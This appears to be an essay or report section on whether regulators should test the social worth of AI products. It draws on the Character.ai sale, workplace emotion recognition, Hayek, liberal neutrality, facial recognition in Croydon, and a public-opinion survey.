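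The platform will probably survive. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

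Character.ai has 21 million user accounts, and the winning bid for it included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.20 an account. The price reflects what the buyer hopes to earn and the legal trouble it expects from continuing state and foreign investigations. It doesn't measure how much users value their companions, or any harm to users and their families.

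State officials intervened in the sale, mainly to protect users' data. According to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*, a group of attorneys general told the judge that the sale had to address privacy and the protection of minors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions the attorneys general had set. The company has since said that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer. These protections are worthwhile, but nobody involved in the sale has to decide whether adults are better off with the service than without it.

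### Emotion recognition at work

Many objections to software that reads employees' emotions are about accuracy. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) shares the EU's doubts about cultural differences and cites a study that found racial bias in how two commercial systems read anger and contempt. Job applicants have also started to game AI hiring systems by changing the words they use. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) says that a machine can never infer someone's true emotional state, although it defends limited uses, such as recognising which remarks convey anger.

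The EU's ban on such monitoring covers accurate software too, and greater accuracy could make the monitoring more harmful. If software could always detect when a call-centre worker was frightened or angry with the manager, the worker could no longer hide those feelings behind a polite voice. The manager could look for people likely to resign or complain, and act before they did. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of research on fairness in software, found seven studies arguing that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair.

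Accuracy matters more when the aim is to prevent accidents. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (2023) suggests that emotion recognition could give early warning of fatigue or stress in factories and warehouses. A system that missed a forklift driver's fatigue could get someone killed, and workers would soon ignore one that raised constant false alarms. More accurate software would remove much of the objection to this use, as long as the employer used the readings only for safety.

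The paper cites an estimate that fatigue costs employers more than $130 billion a year in lost productivity. The benefit of detecting fatigue is only the part of that loss that detection prevents. If cameras prevented 2% of it, the benefit would be about $2.6 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of the cameras and considering the intrusion. Employers could also reduce fatigue with shorter shifts or more breaks. If detection is cheap, some might even keep the long shifts and rely on the alarm.

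An estimate of net social value could favour the forklift cameras and count against the call-centre system, but it could also favour the call-centre system if productivity rose enough. People who think an employer has no right to monitor workers' feelings would still object. Adding a benefit test to the safety review would not fully answer them, because someone would also have to decide whether the purpose was permissible.

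### What a better safety review would fix

One way to separate these losses from the effects of poor safety work is to imagine that a skilled, independent reviewer with plenty of time did the safety review, and to ask which problems would remain.

A cybersecurity expert told Crabtree and colleagues about a clear case of poor safety work. All of the roughly 20 sensors in a car's braking system used machine learning, but the safety engineers who had to approve the system said the vehicle used no machine learning. They needed to know what they were approving, and a theory of social value would not have helped them.

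| Problem | What could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Engineers don't know that the brakes use machine learning | A better safety review |
| A companion responds badly to a suicidal child | A better safety review |
| An algorithm falsely accuses thousands of people of fraud | A better safety review or an efficacy test |
| Hiring software does no better than a lottery | An efficacy test |
| An employer accurately monitors workers' moods | A judgement about purpose |
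| A companion is safe for adults but does them no good | A comparison with life without it |
| AI-written applications make hiring worse | An estimate of the whole category's net social value |

Better safety work can't correct the mistakes in the threshold example either. If the reviewer measured both risks more precisely and confirmed that they were 12 and 9, the regulator would refuse the screening program and approve the horoscope app with more confidence than before.

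## Should regulators judge the worth of a product at all?

The arguments against letting regulators judge a product's worth are strongest for products that people choose for themselves and that affect few others. These arguments are much weaker when an employer or a government makes the choice, or when the product harms people who never use it.

### What buyers know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. But he thought this was a small part of the knowledge an economy needs. The rest is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room in its hold. Each person has a little of it. A central authority can't collect it as statistics, because statisticians lump together things whose differences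 may matter to a decision.

A dyslexic plumber who uses a chatbot to write to her customers knows how long the letters used to take and which jobs she lost because of her spelling. An official who asks whether the country needs another writing tool doesn't know these things, and might reject a product that is worth a great deal to her.

Buyers don't need to know everything either, because they can learn from prices. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for it, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

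But buyers can't learn about a cost from the price if nobody charges them for it. Suppose an AI-written cover letter sells for $10 and is worth $12 to an applicant, but the employer who receives it loses information worth $15. The applicant buys the letter. Even if it costs the seller nothing to produce, society is $3 worse off, and the applicant can't tell that from the price. Most people use chatbots for free, so they don't even see a price.

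Hayek was also arguing against planning a whole economy, which takes far more knowledge than refusing a few products. A regulator with a veto can leave buyers and sellers to decide nearly everything else. A refusal would still override what the plumber knows, so the regulator would need a way to make exceptions, such as the special licences Norway gave doctors for unapproved drugs.

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". When a call centre installs software that monitors its workers' moods, a manager buys it, but the workers know what it is like to be monitored all day. They can look for another job, though that won't help much if other call centres use the same software. People who claim benefits can't switch to another government. For products like these, Hayek's argument is a reason to consult the workers and claimants, whose knowledge doesn't reach the seller through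 the price.

### Ranking ways of life

Many liberal philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls, have argued that the state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes several versions of this principle, including one that forbids the state to justify its actions by appealing to an idea of the good life about which reasonable people disagree. The usual argument for neutrality is that respect requires officials to give the people they coerce a justification those people could accept.

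Suppose a widower spends his evenings talking to an AI companion. If a regulator bans AI companions because it considers human friendship better, it has decided for him how he should spend his evenings. He could reasonably object that the regulator should not make that decision.

The regulator might have other reasons to refuse, though. Perhaps companions raise the suicide rate, or lead health services to cut back on counsellors. The regulator could act on either reason without ranking the widower's way of life below anyone else's. Much of the evidence on net social value also relies on people's own preferences. For example, economists asked students what they would pay for a campus without TikTok. Neutrality therefore rules out some reasons for refusing a product but allows many others.

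In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2012) judges a state's neutrality by whether its policies help and hinder rival ways of life equally. He thinks that checking the government's reasons isn't enough. Legislators might, for example, give one religion official status to make the state more legitimate in the eyes of the majority, without judging whether the religion is true. Their reason would be neutral, but the policy would favour that religion. By Patten's standard, a law that required makers of AI companions to prove that their products benefit society, but let romance novels and video games be sold freely, would be suspect even if its drafters cared only about public health.

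For Patten, however, neutrality is weighty but not absolute. It rests on people's fair opportunity to live by their own ideas, and the state may depart from it when an important enough goal can't be achieved by more neutral means. Neutrality also doesn't protect people whose way of life denies others the same opportunity.

Some philosophers reject neutrality altogether. Joseph Raz argued that valued parts of a culture may not survive without political support. Others say that a state can respect citizens by giving them honest reasons for preferring one way of life, because people can change their minds. This argument is more convincing for subsidies than for bans, because someone who disagrees with a theatre subsidy can still stay at home with an AI companion, while a ban on companions removes that option.

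### Forecasts and permission

Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that inventors should generally not need officials' approval before they release something new, unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm to society. This view can still allow some oversight. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, written by a colleague of his, accepts some testing, certification and regulation, as long as the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict a product.

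Thierer's main example is the internet. In 1982, an MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to use ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, for commercial profit or political purposes. Thierer thinks the people behind such rules meant well but couldn't imagine what an open network would produce. Nobody complained about the lack of online shops because nobody had seen one. Officials who reject a good product may likewise never find out what they prevented.

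René von Schomberg (2013), who does not oppose regulation, gives another example in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*. Microsoft made the Kinect, a motion sensor, for computer games, and surgeons later used it to help them in keyhole surgery. An official deciding whether people needed another games accessory would have had no reason to consider surgery.

Forecasts can also be too optimistic. In *Why Responsible Innovation?* (2019), von Schomberg recalls that experts expected nanotechnology to improve healthcare and the environment. The first products were cosmetics, and later ones included socks that people could wear for weeks without washing. If nobody can predict what a technology will be good for, a regulator should also doubt developers who promise large benefits. And the internet is an awkward example for Thierer, because the government paid for ARPANET long before anyone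 could judge its worth by market demand.

The harm from approving a bad product can be as hard to see as the good from approving a useful one. A programmer who loses work because of AI-written proposals may never know why.

In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), Thierer asked Congress to hold off on premature AI regulation during a "learning period". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) answers this kind of argument with the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily change the course of a new technology, but they don't yet know what it will do. If they wait until they know, companies and customers will already depend on it, and change will be expensive.

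Both sides have a point, so a regulator could make its decisions temporary. It could approve an AI companion in a few regions for two years before making a final decision. If it refused a product, the company could reapply with new evidence or a new use. But even a temporary refusal would have prevented the Kinect's surgical uses if it had kept the device from everyone, so refusing a product outright should require stronger evidence than limiting its launch.

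### Tests of need and competitors

Established companies can use regulation to keep rivals out. Thierer complains that taxi commissions across the United States tried to stop Uber and Lyft from offering people a better service. A test of need also lets established companies argue that their own products already meet the need. In many American states, a company must get a "certificate of need" before it opens certain kinds of healthcare facility, and existing providers can often object.

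Suppose one company supplies most schools with AI tutors, and a newcomer offers one that teaches equally well. Competition might force the first company to cut its price, so that more schools could afford a tutor. A regulator that compared only pupils' test scores would overlook this benefit and find no need for the second tutor.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing at a Senate hearing in 2023. In response, *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, from the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, similarly argued that the cost of complying would hinder competition. But Altman was proposing a licence based mainly on safety, so this danger isn't limited to tests of worth. Large companies can more easily pay for both security audits and studies of social benefit.

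Governments can reduce the danger by applying the same test to products already on sale, which American tobacco law didn't do for old brands of cigarettes. They can also count lower prices and more choice as benefits, and keep the decision away from industry bodies. Hayek disliked central planning, but he didn't favour letting organised industries do the planning either, which he equated with monopoly.

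### Products that produce speech

A regulator that judges the worth of a chatbot comes close to judging whether its answers are worth reading. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the American government argued that courts should decide whether to protect a category of speech by weighing its value against its harm to society. The Supreme Court called this "startling and dangerous". A benefit test for chatbots would probably face a similar challenge in the United States. A government could also easily abuse the test by finding that a chatbot has little social value because it gives unflattering answers about ministers.

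It is still unclear how far American law protects chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to rule, at that early stage, that the output was speech, and the parties settled before the court decided the question. Users may have a right to read a chatbot's output even if the chatbot has no right to speak.

Many AI products raise this problem much less. A camera that recognises faces or a program that sets the pace of work in a warehouse doesn't publish anything. Even with chatbots, a regulator could consider features that have little to do with any particular message, such as notifications that prompt a lonely user to come back. Rules about such features would probably be easier to defend than a judgement on whether the conversations were worth having.

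### Leaving benefit to the market

According to von Schomberg, regulators in modern states usually check a product's safety, quality and efficacy, and the state defines which risks matter. Benefits count as proven if the product succeeds on the market. Because people want different things, the state lets them choose instead of defining benefits for everyone. Von Schomberg notes exceptions, such as the cost-effectiveness tests that some countries apply to medicines, but says that governments have no formal procedure for weighing a particular technology's benefits against its risks.

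This arrangement is a political choice, because governments help decide what succeeds by granting patents, paying for research and determining who can sue whom. Von Schomberg cites a forecast that if the EU spent 3% of its economic output on research and development, it could create 3.7 million jobs by 2025. The forecast took no account of which technologies the money would produce. Markets also respond to what people can pay. Von Schomberg points out that drug companies have neglected malaria because medicines for people in rich countries earn more.

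He wants professional bodies to consider what society should get out of innovation, alongside the existing bodies that assess risk. To avoid imposing one idea of the good life, they would start from goals that EU countries have agreed in a treaty, including social justice, sustainable development, environmental protection and a competitive economy. This is a fairly good reply to the argument from neutrality, since elected governments chose the goals. But the goals are broad and conflict with each other. Warehouse robots might make an economy more competitive but put people out of work, and the treaty doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

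Von Schomberg would assess a whole sector instead of a single product. His example is farming with drones, sensors and driverless tractors. Large agribusinesses could own the data and run unmanned farms from distant offices. Or farmers with farms of all sizes could own and share the data, and sell their crops directly to local customers online. Both futures use much the same machines, so a regulator would learn little about which future to expect by inspecting a tractor.

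His methods are mostly public investment, codes of conduct and forecasts of possible futures. Similarly, Valdivia and Guston (2015), in *Responsible innovation*, look for an alternative to both freeing markets and regulating technologies in advance. Their arguments support asking what a technology is for while people can still change it, more than they support having a regulator refuse a finished product.

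### The proportionality test in Croydon

Human rights law offers a way to judge some uses of AI without adding up all their benefits and harms. When a government interferes with a right such as privacy, courts in Europe commonly ask four questions:

1. Legitimate aim: is the government pursuing a purpose that could justify interfering with the right?
2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that aim?
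3. Necessity: would a less intrusive measure work about as well?
4. Balance: is the gain important enough to justify the interference?

The measure must pass all four. London's Metropolitan Police tested one such measure in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, using cameras mounted on lampposts to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The force plans to install cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

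The cameras easily pass the first test, because finding people wanted for crimes is a legitimate aim. They also pass the second, because they led to arrests, including that of a registered sex offender who received a two-year prison sentence.

Necessity is harder to judge because the published totals don't show how many of the 173 the police would have caught without such heavy use of the cameras. They might have caught some by visiting their homes or by using the cameras on fewer days. If they would have caught 120 anyway, the cameras added only 53 arrests, or one for every 8,900 people who passed. Mark Rowley, the force's commissioner, said that "policing today will fail" if it can't use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). That is a reason to use some new technology, but it doesn't show that these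 cameras work better than a less intrusive method.

The balance between benefit and harm depends on whom the police are looking for. Scanning a crowd to find a murderer is easier to justify than scanning it to find someone who missed a court date over a minor theft. The harms include mistakes, such as the wrongful arrest that the campaign group Big Brother Watch has cited, and the loss of privacy for everyone else. Someone visiting a gay bar or a sexual health clinic in Soho may mind the cameras more than a shopper in Croydon.

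Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the use unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. But it rejected his argument that the use was disproportionate, holding that a negligible intrusion on one person doesn't carry more weight because many others experience it too.

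An estimate of net social value would include the total of small harms. If each of the 470,000 people in Croydon would have paid 50p to avoid the scan, the intrusion cost £235,000, or about £1,400 per arrest. Some people would think that good value, so adding up small harms doesn't necessarily count against the cameras. Others would say that the police should not put a price on privacy.

Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using facial recognition until Parliament has legislated. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism* reports that the minister has promised new laws and said of the technology that "we have to use it proportionately". A law could require police to publish the information needed to show that using it was necessary, such as the offences behind each arrest and what officers had already tried.

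The test fits well with Patten's version of neutrality, because officials can apply it without ranking anyone's way of life. But the test mainly restrains governments, and a product that interferes with nobody's rights doesn't have to pass it.

### Narrower tests of worth

A government could avoid most of the objections by requiring a test of worth only for AI that public bodies use. These bodies already have to decide whether a system they buy is worth the money. Citizens usually can't switch to a competitor, so there is no market success to prove the benefit. And a police force that decides against a camera doesn't stop anyone from selling a product or living as they like. But the test would miss AI companions and the software that private employers impose on their workers.

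A test of worth that covered every product the EU classes as high-risk would include much of the software for hiring and monitoring workers. It makes sense to demand more benefit from a product that can do more harm, and buyers of a useless low-risk product often lose only their own money. But companies would have a lot at stake in each decision, so they would probably lobby and sue. Cover-letter tools would also escape the test, because each one seems harmless.

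Legislators could, in principle, deal with cover-letter tools by making decisions about whole categories of product. A general law treats every seller alike and doesn't leave an official to pick between two similar products. But it can also cover too much. For example, a ban on AI companions for children under 16 would include one that helped autistic teenagers practise conversation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the instinct to legislate on new technology more often than not "outruns its justification". Legislators who share this worry could make a ban expire after five years unless they vote to renew it.

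The mildest option is to make developers publish a justification and let everyone else decide how to respond. Nobody could use this to keep a rival off the market, and the plumber could go on using her chatbot. Companies would be tempted to write something vague about efficiency, so the rules would have to require claims that outsiders can check. For example, the developer of an AI tutor might have to name the best alternative and predict how much better pupils who use the tutor will do on a test they take without AI. Schools could stop buying the tutor if the prediction failed. Publication would do less for people who aren't customers, although a trade union could use an employer's justification when negotiating over monitoring software.

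### What people think should exist

Members of the public seem able to separate what they would use from what they think companies should develop. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 197 people online about ten possible uses of AI. In half of the uses, AI did a job, such as teaching or telemarketing, and the other half were personal health tools. Each participant considered five uses and answered, among other questions, "Do you think a technology like this should be developed?"

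The averages imply that people said yes 84% of the time for the personal tools but only 59% of the time for the jobs. Opinions also varied widely between individual uses:

| AI use | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical advice | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Primary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

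Many people thought that companies should develop an AI telemarketer, although they wouldn't use it themselves. More people would use an AI teacher than thought companies should develop one, but the difference is too small to mean much in a group of 100.

Participants mostly gave reasons about costs and benefits. They appealed to rules more often when discussing the AI teacher, in 30% of their explanations. One wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary". Better test scores in a trial might not persuade that person, but most people could name something that would change their minds. For the five jobs, they mentioned effects on society, such as unemployment, slightly more often than how well the system worked. A safety review would therefore leave out much of what they wanted to know.

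The survey was small, and its participants weren't representative of any country. They also judged short descriptions, not real products. People who often used generative AI were more favourable, while participants who weren't men and people who knew more about AI ethics were less favourable. Opinions may also shift easily, as they did among the parents who read about one discouraging study of chatbots.

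### Who should decide?

Experts can estimate what a product does, but as with radiation, this doesn't give them special authority on whether it is worth having. Hayek noted that relying on experts also creates the problem of choosing them. This problem would be severe for von Schomberg's professional bodies, since a committee of economists and a committee of teachers might reach opposite conclusions about an AI tutor from the same evidence.

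Elected politicians, whom voters can remove, have more right than regulators to judge a product's worth. But few people base their vote on a decision about software, and politicians often depend on companies or public bodies such as the police for information.

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, often chosen partly by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it over several days. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together 50 members of the public to consider technologies such as face recognition. The participants called for stronger laws and independent oversight. Panel members have more time to think than survey respondents, and usually less to gain than officials or companies. But 50 people can't consent for a whole country, and whoever runs the panel chooses the question and the witnesses. The organisers would also need a fair mix of members,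 since keen chatbot users would probably approve more products than people who avoid chatbots.

These groups could share the work. Before cameras go up in Soho, statisticians could estimate how many of the Croydon arrests police would have made anyway. A panel of Londoners could then consider how much they mind being scanned and for which crimes they would accept it. Parliament would decide, and would have to explain itself if it ignored them.
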